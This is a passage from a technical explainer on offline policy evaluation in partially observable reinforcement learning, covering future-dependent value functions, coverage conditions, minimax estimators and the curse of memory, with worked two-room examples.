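*On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that minimising the squared Bellman error is a regression whose inputs are correlated with the noise in its output. This can bias the Q-function considerably, and instruments are one remedy. Uehara and colleagues credit earlier work on learning system dynamics with the idea of using histories as instruments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses Uehara and colleagues' method alongside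 estimators for confounded logs, which rely on related "bridge functions".

Unlike in the usual economic setting, the equation here may have many solutions. For example, if the room emitted two independent signals at the same step, we could apply the function above to either signal or average the two results. These functions differ, but they all give an estimate of 1. We can use any solution, as long as every solution gives the same policy value.

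### When does the equation determine the value?

Uehara and colleagues prove that every solution of the history equation gives the correct value under three conditions:

- **Existence:** The equation has a solution. This is guaranteed if a future-dependent value function exists, because the derivation shows that any such function solves the equation.
- **Invertibility:** If a function of the latent state averages zero given every history, the function itself must be zero. A zero history-level residual then implies a zero residual in each latent state.
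- **Overlap:** The density ratio over latent states and the action ratios are finite. The latent states that the target policy visits are then all in the log.

The proof combines these conditions with the error identity used for visible states. Invertibility makes the residual zero in every latent state in the log, and overlap extends this to every latent state the target policy visits, so the estimate has zero error.

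With finitely many states, observations and actions, we can check the first two conditions using the ranks of two matrices. A future-dependent value function exists if the matrix of probabilities of each future given each latent state in the log has rank equal to the number of these states. Invertibility holds if the matrix of joint probabilities of latent states and histories has the same rank.

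Both rank conditions hold exactly when the joint matrix of futures and histories has a rank equal to the number of latent states. In the two-room example, this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each signal and a column for each first action. Its rank is 2, and there are two rooms. An analyst can estimate this rank from a log, but usually doesn't know how many latent states there are.

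### How each condition can fail

**An uninformative signal.** Suppose $y$ is 1 half the time in both rooms. The average of $U(y)$ would have to be 1 after Left and 0 after Right, but no function $U$ can do this because $y$ has the same distribution in both cases. The best compromise has an average of 0.5, which is also the final estimate.

The same thing happens in the lengthened two-room example from the previous section, where ten blank steps separate the signal from the reward. At the last step, the future observation is blank. Importance sampling and methods that use the whole history as the state both get this example right. Here, however, the analyst can detect the failure, because the history-level residual is 0.5 after Left and −0.5 after Right.

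Using more future observations can help when one isn't enough to stand in for the hidden state. Suppose three different first actions lead to three rooms, where the signal is 1 with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first room gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. We want a function of the signal whose average in each room equals that room's reward. No function of a single signal does this, because its two values would have to satisfy three conflicting equations, one for each room. If each room emits two independent signals in a row, a function can have the right average in all three rooms by taking values of about 2.22 after two ones, −1.39 after one of each and 0.56 after two zeros.

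The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the three rooms gave rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a single signal would be enough, with the same values of 4/3 and −1/3 as before.

**An uninformative history.** Suppose the analyst doesn't use the first action as the history at the second step. Only one equation remains, which averages over the whole log:

$$0.5\,U(1) + 0.5\,U(0) = 0.5.$$

The correct solution satisfies it, but so do the values 0.8 and 0.2, which give an estimate of 0.68, and the constant 0.5, which gives 0.5. In general, the estimate is $0.2 + 0.6\,U(1)$, so it could be any number. All these solutions have zero residual, and more data won't help choose between them.

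The estimate can be wrong when an action is missing from the log. If the logging policy always goes Right, the log contains only room B. A function that is zero everywhere then satisfies every equation and gives an estimate of 0, but the true value is 1. The rank conditions don't rule this out, because they cover only the latent states in the log.

A small residual is therefore good evidence that a solution exists, provided the helper class is rich enough, but not evidence of invertibility or overlap.

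### The minimax algorithm

To find a solution from data, Uehara and colleagues adapt the helper-function method for visible states. The candidate $U$ is now a function of the future and the helper $g$ is a function of the history. For infinite episodes with discount factor $\gamma$, and with a prime marking the next step, the algorithm solves

$$\min_U \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\rho\left(r + \gamma U(f')\right) - U(f)\right) g(\tau) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\, g(\tau)^2\right],$$

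replacing the expectation with an average over the log. It then averages the fitted $U$ over the futures at the start of the episodes.

If the helper can be any function of the history, the maximum is the mean squared history-level residual divided by $2\lambda$. The positive constant $\lambda$ can stay fixed as the log grows. The residual then falls at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of data points, whereas the researchers could prove only a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ without $\lambda$.

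The paper suggests using a neural network for the candidates and a simpler class, such as linear functions, for the helpers. The inner maximum then has an explicit formula, so ordinary gradient descent can solve the remaining problem.

If both classes are linear, there is no need for an iterative search at all. Let $\phi(f)$ be the features of the future, $\psi(\tau)$ the features of the history, and $U(f) = \phi(f)^\top\alpha$. We then solve

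$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\psi(\tau)\left(\rho\left(r + \gamma\,\phi(f')^\top\alpha\right) - \phi(f)^\top\alpha\right)\right] = 0.$$

Least-squares temporal differences, in its version for state values, solves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\phi(s)\left(\rho\left(r + \gamma\,\phi(s')^\top\alpha\right) - \phi(s)^\top\alpha\right)\right] = 0.$$

The only difference is that the state has become the future in some places and the history in others. For the second step of the two-room example, with one feature for each signal and one for each first action, the two sets of equations are

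$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the left, the history is the first action, and the solution is 4/3 and −1/3. On the right, the signal serves as the state, and the solution is 0.8 and 0.2. Both sets use the same log, but only the left set uses the connection between the first action and the final reward.

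### The finite-sample guarantee

Zhang and Jiang restated the guarantee in 2024 for episodes of $H$ steps. It requires realizability for future-dependent value functions and completeness for history-level residuals. With $n$ independent episodes and finite classes $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, the error is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most of order

$$H \cdot B \cdot K \cdot \sqrt{C} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{C_\rho \ln\left(|\mathcal{U}||\mathcal{G}|/\eta\right)}{n}}.$$

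| Factor | Meaning | Value at the second step of the two-room example |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Number of steps | 2 |
| $B$ | Largest absolute value of any candidate (plus 1) or helper | At least 7/3 |
| $K$ | Largest ratio of the latent-state residual to the history-level residual, as root mean squares | 1 |
| $C$ | Largest density ratio over latent states | 2 |
| $C_\rho$ | Largest action ratio | 2 (from the first step) |

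The logarithm measures the size of the two classes. The factors $H$ and $\sqrt{C}$ are similar to those for visible states, and $C$ concerns latent states instead of histories.

The factor $K$ measures how much the history can conceal. It is 1 in the two-room example because the first action reveals the room. If the history were only an earlier signal with an accuracy of 80%, the residuals in the two rooms could partly cancel, and $K$ would be 5/3. With an accuracy of 51%, it would be 50. Without invertibility, it could be infinite. (In their version for infinite episodes, Uehara and colleagues have $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $H$, and a further factor that depends on $\lambda$.)

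The bound contains no explicit product of action ratios, but the factor $B$ could still be large. If the signal in the two-room example were only 51% accurate, the solution would take the values 25.5 and −24.5. Whether the method avoids the curse of horizon depends on how these functions grow with episode length, which the next section covers.

The analyst also has to choose how much of the future and the history to use. Longer futures make it more likely that a solution exists, and longer histories are more informative about the latent state, but both require larger function classes. With 10 possible observations, a function of three observations may need 1,000 separate values, before counting actions. Uehara and colleagues acknowledge that the burden can grow exponentially with the length of the future. They argue that this length can be much shorter than the episode, and leave the automatic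 choice of lengths to future work.

### The CartPole experiment

Uehara and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers hid the true state by adding independent Gaussian noise to each of these values at every step.

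The researchers trained an expert policy on the true states and made two imitations of it, one from states and actions and one from noisy observations and actions. The logging policy followed the first imitation, with noisy observations as its input, but acted at random 30% of the time. The target policies followed the second imitation but acted at random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Each log contained 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

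The new estimator used a three-step history and a one-step future. A recurrent neural network first compressed the history by learning to predict the noisy observation, and the helper function took this prediction as its input. The baselines were importance sampling and a naive minimax estimator that treated the current observation as the state.

The new estimator had a lower mean squared error than both alternatives. The paper reports the errors only in plots on a logarithmic scale, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely. The advantage was similar when the logging policy acted at random only 10% of the time.

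They also varied the history and future windows, using 20 seeds. Extending the history from one step to three made little difference, which they took to mean that one step was almost enough to identify the latent state in this task. Extending the future by one or two steps slightly increased the bias, probably because the function then had more inputs to learn from. The width of the kernel defining the helper class also had little effect, except that a very small width increased the variance.

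These results are encouraging, but CartPole with noise is an easy case of hidden state. Every observation contains a noisy version of the entire state, and the noise is independent at each step, so a few observations together provide most of the relevant information. The experiment doesn't test how the method performs when a variable is missing from the observations or when the relevant information appeared long ago, as in the lengthened two-room example.

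The naive estimator used only the current observation, while the new one also used earlier steps. A minimax estimator or fitted-Q evaluation that treated the last few steps as the state would have been a more demanding comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using the history as an instrument and how much came from having more information.

Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2023) published their code in the repository *neurips2023 future dependent ope*, but there appears to be no independent replication. Later work has mainly developed the theory. In *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, for example, Zhu and Lu (2026) study a version for policies with memory. Jajoo ran simulations, but with a different estimator and in a gridworld designed to illustrate an impossibility result. The practical evidence for the method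 therefore still comes mostly from one synthetic task.

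## When does the future-based method need only a moderate amount of data?

Two factors in the future-based method's error bound could still grow exponentially with episode length. Zhang and Jiang examined both in 2024.

One is $B$, the largest value that any candidate or helper takes. The candidates must include a future-dependent value function, so $B$ is at least that function's largest value. With rewards between 0 and 1, an ordinary value function can't exceed the number of steps. A future-dependent value function only has to have the right average in each latent state, so its individual values have no such limit.

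The other is $K$, which measures how much of the latent-state residual can go undetected when we only observe the history. Uehara and colleagues gave conditions under which $K$ is finite, but it can still be enormous.

### How large does the function get?

Suppose the signal in the two-room example is correct with probability $p$ instead of 0.8. The function must now satisfy

$$p\,U(1) + (1-p)\,U(0) = 1, \qquad (1-p)\,U(1) + p\,U(0) = 0,$$

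and the solution is

$$U(1) = \frac{p}{2p-1}, \qquad U(0) = -\frac{1-p}{2p-1}.$$

The values grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1/2.

This growth is harmless in the two-step example, where the estimate equals that of importance sampling. It does matter in the version with 20 decisions, where the room emits a fresh signal before each of the 19 useless button presses. The last column below gives the number of episodes needed for a typical error of 0.1, from a large-sample calculation that uses the first action as the history:

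| Signal accuracy | $U(1)$ | $U(0)$ | Episodes needed, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 5,500 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 93,000 |
| 0.51 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2.3 million |

At each button press, an action ratio of 2 or 0 multiplies the next value of $U$, which adds noise about as large as $U$ itself. This noise adds up across steps instead of multiplying, so even with the nearly useless signal in the last row, the future-based method needs far fewer episodes than the 100 million that importance sampling needs.

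Here the size of $U$ depends only on the accuracy of the signal. To get a general guarantee, we need to construct $U$ in any environment and show that it stays small. The equation usually has many solutions, and only one of them needs to be small.

### Two constructions with exponential bounds

One solution is the importance-sampling function from the previous section, which multiplies the total future reward by the product of the remaining action ratios. If the logged actions were chosen by coin toss and the target policy is deterministic, the function's range doubles with each additional decision.

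Another option is to treat the definition as a set of linear equations, with one equation for each latent state and one unknown for each possible future. There are usually far more futures than latent states, so many solutions can exist. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared values. Uehara and colleagues bounded the size of $U$ using $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of future probabilities. This value is close to zero when two different combinations of latent states give nearly the same future probabilities.

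Zhang and Jiang show that $\sigma_{\min}$ also becomes tiny when probability is spread over many possible futures. With $O$ observations, $A$ actions and $L$ steps left, there are $(OA)^L$ possible futures. If the logging policy and the environment are fairly random, each future has a very small probability, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most of order $\sqrt{S}/(OA)^{L/2}$ for $S$ latent states. With two observations, two actions and 20 steps left, the denominator is about a million.

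The bound can show this exponential growth even when the function does not. Suppose the future consists of one signal with 80% accuracy, followed by 19 button presses chosen by coin toss. The bound from $\sigma_{\min}$ is then about 1,200, but the pseudo-inverse solution takes only the values 4/3 and −1/3, because it does not depend on the button presses. The bound is so loose because it treats each of the million possible futures as a separate coordinate, without accounting for how rare each one is.

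### Weighting futures by their probability

Zhang and Jiang instead minimise a weighted sum of squares. They credit *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) with an earlier use of the same weighting. The weight of a future is its probability added up over the latent states:

$$Z(f) = \sum_s P_b(f \mid s), \qquad p_f(s) = \frac{P_b(f \mid s)}{Z(f)}.$$

The numbers $p_f(s)$ add up to 1. They are the probabilities of the latent states after seeing the future $f$, if all latent states were equally likely beforehand. The solution has the form

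$$U(f) = \sum_s p_f(s)\,x(s),$$

where the numbers $x(s)$ are chosen to give the right average in each latent state. To find them, imagine someone who sees the future and guesses the latent state by drawing from $p_f$. Let $G(s,s')$ be the probability of guessing $s'$ when the truth is $s$. The average of $U$ in state $s$ is then $\sum_{s'} G(s,s')\,x(s')$, and we set this equal to $V(s)$, the target policy's value from $s$.

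For the two-room example with 80% accuracy, the guess is right 68% of the time, so

$$0.68\,x(\text{A}) + 0.32\,x(\text{B}) = 1, \qquad 0.32\,x(\text{A}) + 0.68\,x(\text{B}) = 0.$$

This gives $x(\text{A}) = 1.89$ and $x(\text{B}) = -0.89$. After $y=1$, the average is $0.8 \times 1.89 - 0.2 \times 0.89 = 4/3$, as before.

If 19 coin-toss buttons follow the signal, every $P_b(f \mid s)$ and $Z(f)$ are divided by $2^{19}$. The factor cancels in $p_f$, so $G$ and $x$ don't change. Since $U(f)$ is an average of the $x(s)$, $|U(f)|$ is at most the largest $|x(s)|$. This bound depends on how well the future reveals the latent state, not on the number of possible futures.

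### Outcome coverage

Zhang and Jiang call the condition that keeps $U$ small "outcome coverage". One of their two versions limits the weighted sum of squares, but its bound can grow with the square root of the number of latent states, even in the easy case where the two policies are the same. With 10,000 latent states, that would be a factor of 100.

Their main result therefore uses the other version, which also takes account of the reward. Let $R(f)$ be the total reward in a future. (They assume that the observations and actions determine it, unlike in the two-room example.) The solution becomes

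$$U(f) = R(f)\sum_s p_f(s)\,x(s),$$

again with $x$ chosen to give the right averages. Outcome coverage requires every $x(s)$, at every step, to be at most $C_{\text{out}}$ in size. Since $R(f)$ is at most $H$, no value of $U$ can then exceed $H \cdot C_{\text{out}}$.

When the two policies are the same, setting every $x(s)$ to 1 works, because $U(f)$ is then the total future reward. So $C_{\text{out}} = 1$, regardless of the number of latent states or the length of the episode.

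At the other extreme, the policies may differ while the future fully reveals the latent state. In that case $x(s)$ is the target policy's value from $s$ divided by the logging policy's value from $s$. If the target policy would earn 10 over the ten remaining steps and the logging policy would earn 0.1, the ratio is 100, even though the problem is not hard. Zhang and Jiang suggest adding a constant to every reward. Adding 1 per step changes the ratio to $20/10.1$, or about 2, and the analyst can subtract the extra 10 at the end.

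Outcome coverage depends on what happens after the current step, including the rewards, and does not depend on the starting distribution. Coverage conditions for visible states concern how often the two policies reach a state, so they depend on what happens before the current step.

The constant can also overstate the problem. For the two-room example without the reward weighting, $x(\text{A})$ is about 1,250 when the signal is 51% accurate, although $U$ never exceeds 25.5. The large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel in the average, but a bound on their individual sizes doesn't account for this. The version with squares gives about 35, so it is the better of the two in this example.

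If the future says nothing about the latent state, as when only blanks remain in the lengthened two-room example, no constant is large enough.

### What the history can safely conceal

To study $K$, let Left lead to room A with probability $q$ and otherwise to room B, and let Right do the reverse. The target policy still always goes Left, so its true value is now $q$. The history at the second step is the first action, which no longer determines the room.

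If $q = 0.6$ and a candidate has a residual of $+1$ in room A and $-1$ in room B, its history-level residual is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ after Left and $-0.2$ after Right. The residual in the rooms is five times as large as the one the analyst can measure, so $K = 5$.

But this candidate isn't as bad as $K$ suggests. The target policy also reaches the rooms in a 60/40 mixture, so the average residual under that policy is also 0.2. The cancellation that hides the residual from the analyst also removes most of it from the error in the value. The original bound doesn't account for this because it first converts the history-level residual to a latent-state residual in the log, then separately converts that to a residual under the target policy's visits.

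Zhang and Jiang combine the two steps. They look for effective history weights, which are any function $w$ of the history such that, for every candidate,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(\tau_h)\,\delta_h(\tau_h)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\delta_h(s_h)\right].$$

Summing the right side over the steps gives the error in the value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most the root mean square of the weights times the root mean square of the history-level residual. The algorithm minimises the second factor, so we only need weights whose mean square is moderate.

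The product of past action ratios is one such function, but its mean square can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

A better choice uses the fact that the history-level residual is an average over the belief. If the weighted average belief in the log equals the average belief under the target policy, the equation above holds for every candidate. The weights therefore only need to satisfy

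$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(\tau_h)\,b(\tau_h)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[b(\tau_h)\right],$$

where $b(\tau_h)$ is the belief written as a list of probabilities. This is one equation for each latent state, instead of one for each history. In the version with 20 decisions, weights of 2 after Left and 0 after Right satisfy it at every later step, because the buttons don't affect the belief. Their mean square is 2.

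### Belief coverage

Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[b(\tau_h)\,b(\tau_h)^\top]$, a matrix that records how the beliefs in the log vary, and let $d_e$ be the target policy's average belief, which is also its distribution over latent states. Zhang and Jiang use the weights

$$w(\tau_h) = b(\tau_h)^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_e, \qquad \text{with mean square } d_e^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_e.$$

Belief coverage requires this mean square to be at most some constant $C_{\text{bel}}$ at every step. If the two policies are the same, a weight of 1 for every history works, and $C_{\text{bel}}$ is 1.

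If the history reveals the latent state, $C_{\text{bel}}$ is the mean square of the ordinary density ratio over latent states. Otherwise it is at least that large. With $q = 0.6$, for example, the mean square of the density ratio over rooms is 1.04, but $C_{\text{bel}}$ is 2. The log contains plenty of visits to both rooms, but the analyst has to rely on episodes that began with Left, which make up half of the log.

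In their 2025 paper, Zhang and Jiang distinguish this policy-specific coverage from uniform coverage, whose constant works for all target policies. The uniform constant is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of $\Sigma$. In the two-room example it is $2/(2q-1)^2$:

| Probability $q$ | Constant for this target policy | Constant for all policies | $K^2C$ in the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|
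| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 200 | 110 |

The last column shows the factor that the original bound has in place of $C_{\text{bel}}$, where $C$ is the largest density ratio over rooms. The amount of data needed for a given error is proportional to this factor, so at $q = 0.6$ the new analysis reduces the requirement by a factor of 15 without changing the algorithm.

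The uniform constant is large because it allows for mixtures that no policy could produce. At $q = 0.6$, no policy can be in room A more than 60% of the time, but the constant also covers a mixture that is entirely room A. Zhang and Jiang prove that $K$ has the same weakness. If the candidates are varied enough and every latent state appears reasonably often in the log, $K$ can be moderate only if the uniform constant is too.

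Policy-specific coverage also makes the earlier invertibility condition unnecessary for getting the right value. If the history-level residual is zero and suitable weights exist, the value estimate has zero error, even if the residuals in individual latent states are nonzero.

$C_{\text{bel}}$ can still be large. For example, it is 100 if the logging policy goes Left only 1% of the time. It also depends on what the history contains. When $q = 1$ and the history contains only an earlier signal from the same room, a signal with 80% accuracy gives weights of 8/3 after a 1 and −2/3 after a 0, with a mean square of 3.8. With 51% accuracy, the mean square is about 2,500. The negative weight cancels the contribution of room B episodes where the signal was wrongly 1. Unlike a density ratio, these weights can be negative because they only have to give the right average belief.

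Longer histories can only reduce this constant, because they provide more information about the latent state. Zhang and Jiang therefore recommend using the whole history and the whole future, whereas Uehara and colleagues had to choose how many steps of each to keep.

The weights have even less to match when all the candidates' residuals depend on only a few features of the latent state. If there are five such features, the weights need to match only the averages of those five, even if there are thousands of latent states.

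### The polynomial bound

Putting the two forms of coverage together gives the main guarantee. As before, it requires realizability for future-dependent value functions and completeness for history-level residuals, and both policies must be memoryless. Zhang and Jiang also assume that the largest values in the two classes are not much larger than the bound on $U$ requires. With $n$ episodes, and with probability at least $1-\eta$, the error is at most of order

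$$H^2\,(C_{\text{out}} + 1)\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{bel}}\,C_\rho \ln\left(|\mathcal{U}||\mathcal{G}|/\eta\right)}{n}}.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from adding the errors over the steps, and the other from the range of $U$. If the coverage constants don't depend on the episode length, the amount of data needed grows as $H^4$.

That is polynomial, but it isn't necessarily small. Suppose $C_{\text{out}}$, $C_{\text{bel}}$ and the largest action ratio $C_\rho$ are all 2, there are a million candidates and a million helpers, and $\eta = 0.05$. The table compares the number of episodes for an error of 1 with the number from the bound for importance sampling that Jiang and Xie give, leaving out constant factors in both:

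| Steps | Future-based method | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 million | 310,000 |
| 20 | 180 million | 1.3 billion |
| 40 | 2.8 billion | $5 \times 10^{15}$ |

For short episodes, importance sampling has the better guarantee and needs fewer assumptions. The proof of the polynomial bound contains a constant of 50, which would multiply the numbers in the middle column by 2,500 and move the crossover to about 30 steps. These worst-case bounds can be pessimistic, as the 5,500 episodes in the example with 20 decisions show, so they are more useful for seeing how the data requirement grows than for planning a study.

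### An algorithm that learns the history weights

The history weights first appeared only in the proof, but Zhang and Jiang also turn them into a second algorithm. It replaces the helper class with a class $\mathcal{W}$ of possible weights and solves

$$\min_U \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(\tau_h)\left(\rho_h\left(r_h + U(f_{h+1})\right) - U(f_h)\right)\right]\right|.$$

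If $\mathcal{W}$ contains a correct weight function, the maximum is at least as large as the error in the value, so making the maximum small makes the error small. The method never squares the residual, so it avoids the double-sampling problem and doesn't need completeness. This is the same idea as minimax Q-function learning for visible states, with history weights in place of the density ratio.

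In the two-room example with $q = 1$, suppose $\mathcal{W}$ contains only the correct weights, 2 after Left and 0 after Right. The second step then requires only that $U$ average 1 in room A. A function that equals 1 for both signals meets this requirement, and it gives the right estimate even if the signal is useless. If $\mathcal{W}$ also contained the reverse weights, $U$ would have to average 0 in room B too, which is impossible if the signal is useless. A larger class is more likely to contain the correct weights, but each candidate $U$ must then meet more requirements.

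The guarantee allows for imperfect classes. If the best candidate violates the weighted equations by at most $\varepsilon_U$, and replacing the correct weights with the closest ones in the weight class changes those equations by at most $\varepsilon_W$, the bound increases by $\varepsilon_U + \varepsilon_W$. The classes don't have to contain the particular functions constructed in the proofs, because any correct solution is enough.

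The rest of the bound has the same form as before, except that a constant $C_{\max}$ replaces $\sqrt{C_{\text{bel}}}$. This constant is the largest absolute value among the entries of $\Sigma^{-1} d_e$, and it limits every weight instead of their mean square. At $q = 0.6$ the two entries are 6 and −4, so the data requirement includes a factor of $6^2 = 36$ where the original algorithm has 2. The weights never exceed 2, so much of that factor comes from looseness in the bound. Zhang and Jiang note that one can also use the mean square again by splitting the log into groups, averaging within each group and taking the median of the averages, which makes a few very large weights less harmful.

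| | Original algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate class | Contains a future-dependent value function | Contains a function that nearly satisfies the weighted equations |
| Second class | Contains the history-level residual of every candidate | Contains the history weights, or can combine its members to form them |
| Belief coverage | Mean square of the weights | Limit on every weight |
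| Outcome coverage | Required for the polynomial bound | Required for the polynomial bound |

Which algorithm is easier to use depends on what the analyst knows. Completeness gets harder to satisfy with every candidate added, while the second algorithm needs only one correct weight function in $\mathcal{W}$. The product of past action ratios is always a correct weight function, and the analyst can compute it. Including it in $\mathcal{W}$ would guarantee realizability, but its exponential range would make the bound too loose to be useful. The realizability assumption therefore helps only if $\mathcal{W}$ contains a correct weight function with small values.

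### The assumptions that remain strong

Both requirements on the second class would be easy to meet if the analyst knew the beliefs. The history-level residuals and the history weights are all linear functions of the belief, with one coefficient for each latent state, so a class of such functions would contain them. But computing the belief requires a model of the environment. Zhang and Jiang (2025) show how to build suitable classes from a list of candidate models that includes the true one. Without such a list, the analyst has to hope that a neural network or some other flexible class is rich enough to meet both requirements. The class of all functions of the history is too large to use, because even the logarithm of its size grows exponentially with the length of the history.

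Another difficulty is that the coverage constants are defined in terms of the latent states, so an analyst without a model of the environment can't compute $C_{\text{out}}$ or $C_{\text{bel}}$ from the log. The theorem gives conditions under which the method should work, but no way to test whether a particular log meets them. It also doesn't show that the constants stay moderate in longer episodes. They do in the examples here because the room never changes and the signals are equally informative at every step.

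Zhu and Lu try to weaken the coverage requirement by treating histories with similar beliefs as the same. For a method that uses whole histories as the state, this can replace an exponential constant with a polynomial one if values change smoothly with the belief. However, the error bound shrinks slowly. In their example, it falls as $n^{-1/8}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 256 times as much data. That method also requires two independent next steps from the same belief, which ordinary logged data doesn't contain. Their version for future-dependent value functions avoids this double sampling but still assumes realizability and completeness.

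All the 2024 guarantees also depend on a memoryless logging policy. Jajoo shows that if the logging policy has memory, the data needed can grow exponentially even when uniform belief coverage and a related condition on futures both hold with small constants.

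## What happens when the target policy or the logging policy has memory?

The future-based guarantees require both policies to be memoryless, but a policy often needs memory to perform well. In the corridor example by Kaelbling and colleagues, three of the four squares look identical, so a memoryless policy must treat them alike. If the policy always moves east, a robot that starts on the fourth square, beyond the goal, stays against the wall until a move goes wrong. A policy with memory can move east twice and then turn back if the robot hasn't reached the goal, since the robot is then probably on the fourth square.

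Logging policies often have memory too. A doctor considers how a patient responded to earlier doses, and a health app might skip a prompt because it sent one that morning. If the policy remembers only recorded information, the log is still unconfounded and importance sampling is still unbiased. But memory may make it harder to evaluate the target policy with much less data than importance sampling needs.

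### The curse of memory

Suppose the target policy remembers $m_h$ at step $h$. Its future reward now depends on both the latent state and $m_h$, so its value function becomes $V_h(s_h, m_h)$. A future-dependent value function must then have the right average for every combination of the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[U_h(f_h, m_h) \mid s_h, m_h\right] = V_h(s_h, m_h).$$

The log must now cover these combinations, not just the latent states. In the two-room version with 20 decisions, suppose the target policy goes Left and then chooses each button using the last $k$ button presses. If this policy is deterministic, it always produces the same $k$ presses at a given step, but a coin-toss log contains them with probability $2^{-k}$. The density ratio for the room and the remembered presses together is therefore $2^{k+1}$. It is 2 without memory, 64 if the policy remembers five presses and 2,048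 if it remembers ten. If the policy remembers everything, the ratio is again the full product of action ratios.

Zhang and Jiang named this the "curse of memory" in 2024. They extended the future-based method to policies whose memory is a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of memory states as observations arrive. Such a policy can react to something that happened long ago, for example by remembering only whether an alarm has ever sounded. In that example, the guarantee can stay useful if both memory states are common in the log, but it weakens quickly as the memory holds more detail. Zhang and Jiang suspected that avoiding the curse would require special structure in the policy.

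### Why logged histories are not enough

Zhang and Jiang (2025) show that the difficulty affects a much wider group of methods. They call a method model-free if the only information it uses about the target policy is the policy's action probabilities on logged histories. Importance sampling, fitted-Q evaluation and the future-based method are all model-free in this sense.

The proof uses a task with no hidden state. Each episode has $H$ steps, with a choice between Left and Right at each. Only the choice at step $H-1$ matters. Left leads to a reward of 1 and Right to a reward of 0. The logging policy picks Left or Right with equal probability at every step.

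Two target policies both go Left at every step up to $H-2$. At step $H-1$, the first goes Left again and the second goes Right, so their values are 1 and 0. Their actions differ only after an unbroken run of $H-2$ Lefts. With 20 steps, about one logged episode in 260,000 begins with such a run.

Until one of these episodes appears in the log, a model-free method receives the same input for both policies, so it can't be accurate for both. The number of episodes needed therefore grows like $2^H$, even though every coverage condition holds with a small constant, and even if the analyst knows the environment exactly.

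That last detail shows that the obstacle is narrow. An analyst who knows the environment can run each policy in it and observe the reward. The theorem excludes this by definition, because the simulation requires running the policy on histories that aren't in the log. Someone evaluating a computer program or a written treatment rule can usually do that, so they don't have to use a model-free method.

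### Fitting a model and running the policy in it

If the environment is unknown, the analyst can estimate it first. Zhang and Jiang analyse a simple method of this kind, which starts from a list of candidate models that includes the true one:

1. Discard every candidate whose observations carry too little information about its latent state (the exact condition follows below).
2. Compute the probability of the logged episodes under each remaining candidate, and keep the candidate with the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation. The logging policy's action probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they don't affect the choice.
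3. Run the target policy in the chosen model and average its total reward.

The last step makes the method model-based. The simulated episodes can include the long run of Lefts that the log lacks, so the method can distinguish the two policies in the impossibility proof.

In the two-room example, suppose the candidates are the true environment and the modified one from earlier, where the room depends on the signal. Complete episodes can distinguish them because their probabilities differ. For example, an episode of going Left, seeing $y=0$ and earning 1 has probability 0.1 in the true environment and 0.02 in the modified one. After 20 episodes, the log is typically about 20,000 times as likely under the true model. Running the target policy in that model gives the correct value, 1.

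The guarantee depends on a revealing condition, which uses the guessing probabilities from the discussion of outcome coverage. These probabilities form a matrix with a row for each guessed latent state and a column for each true one. The revealing constant $C_{\text{rev}}$ is the 1-norm of this matrix's inverse (its largest column sum of absolute values).

Single-step revealing means $C_{\text{rev}}$ is moderate when the guess uses only the current observation. Multi-step revealing means $C_{\text{rev}}$ is moderate when the guess uses the whole logged future, including later actions. If the state is one of two rooms and a signal identifies it with accuracy $p$, $C_{\text{rev}}$ is $1/(2p-1)^2$. This is 1 for a perfect signal, 2.8 for 80% accuracy and 2,500 for 51%.

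With $n$ episodes and a finite list $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, the error is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most of order

$$H^2\, C_{\text{rev}}^2\, C_{\text{cov}} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\eta)}{n}}.$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ compares the model's one-step errors under the two policies. It is 1 if the policies are the same, and it is at most the uniform belief-coverage constant divided by the smallest probability with which a logged action was chosen. The bound avoids the product of action ratios even when the target policy uses its whole history, but it is sensitive to weak signals. Lowering the signal accuracy from 80% to 70% raises the required number of episodes by a factor of about 26.

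The table below summarises Zhang and Jiang's results. "Yes" means the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the episode length, the coverage and revealing constants, and the other quantities in the bound. "No" means some problems that satisfy the conditions need exponentially many episodes.

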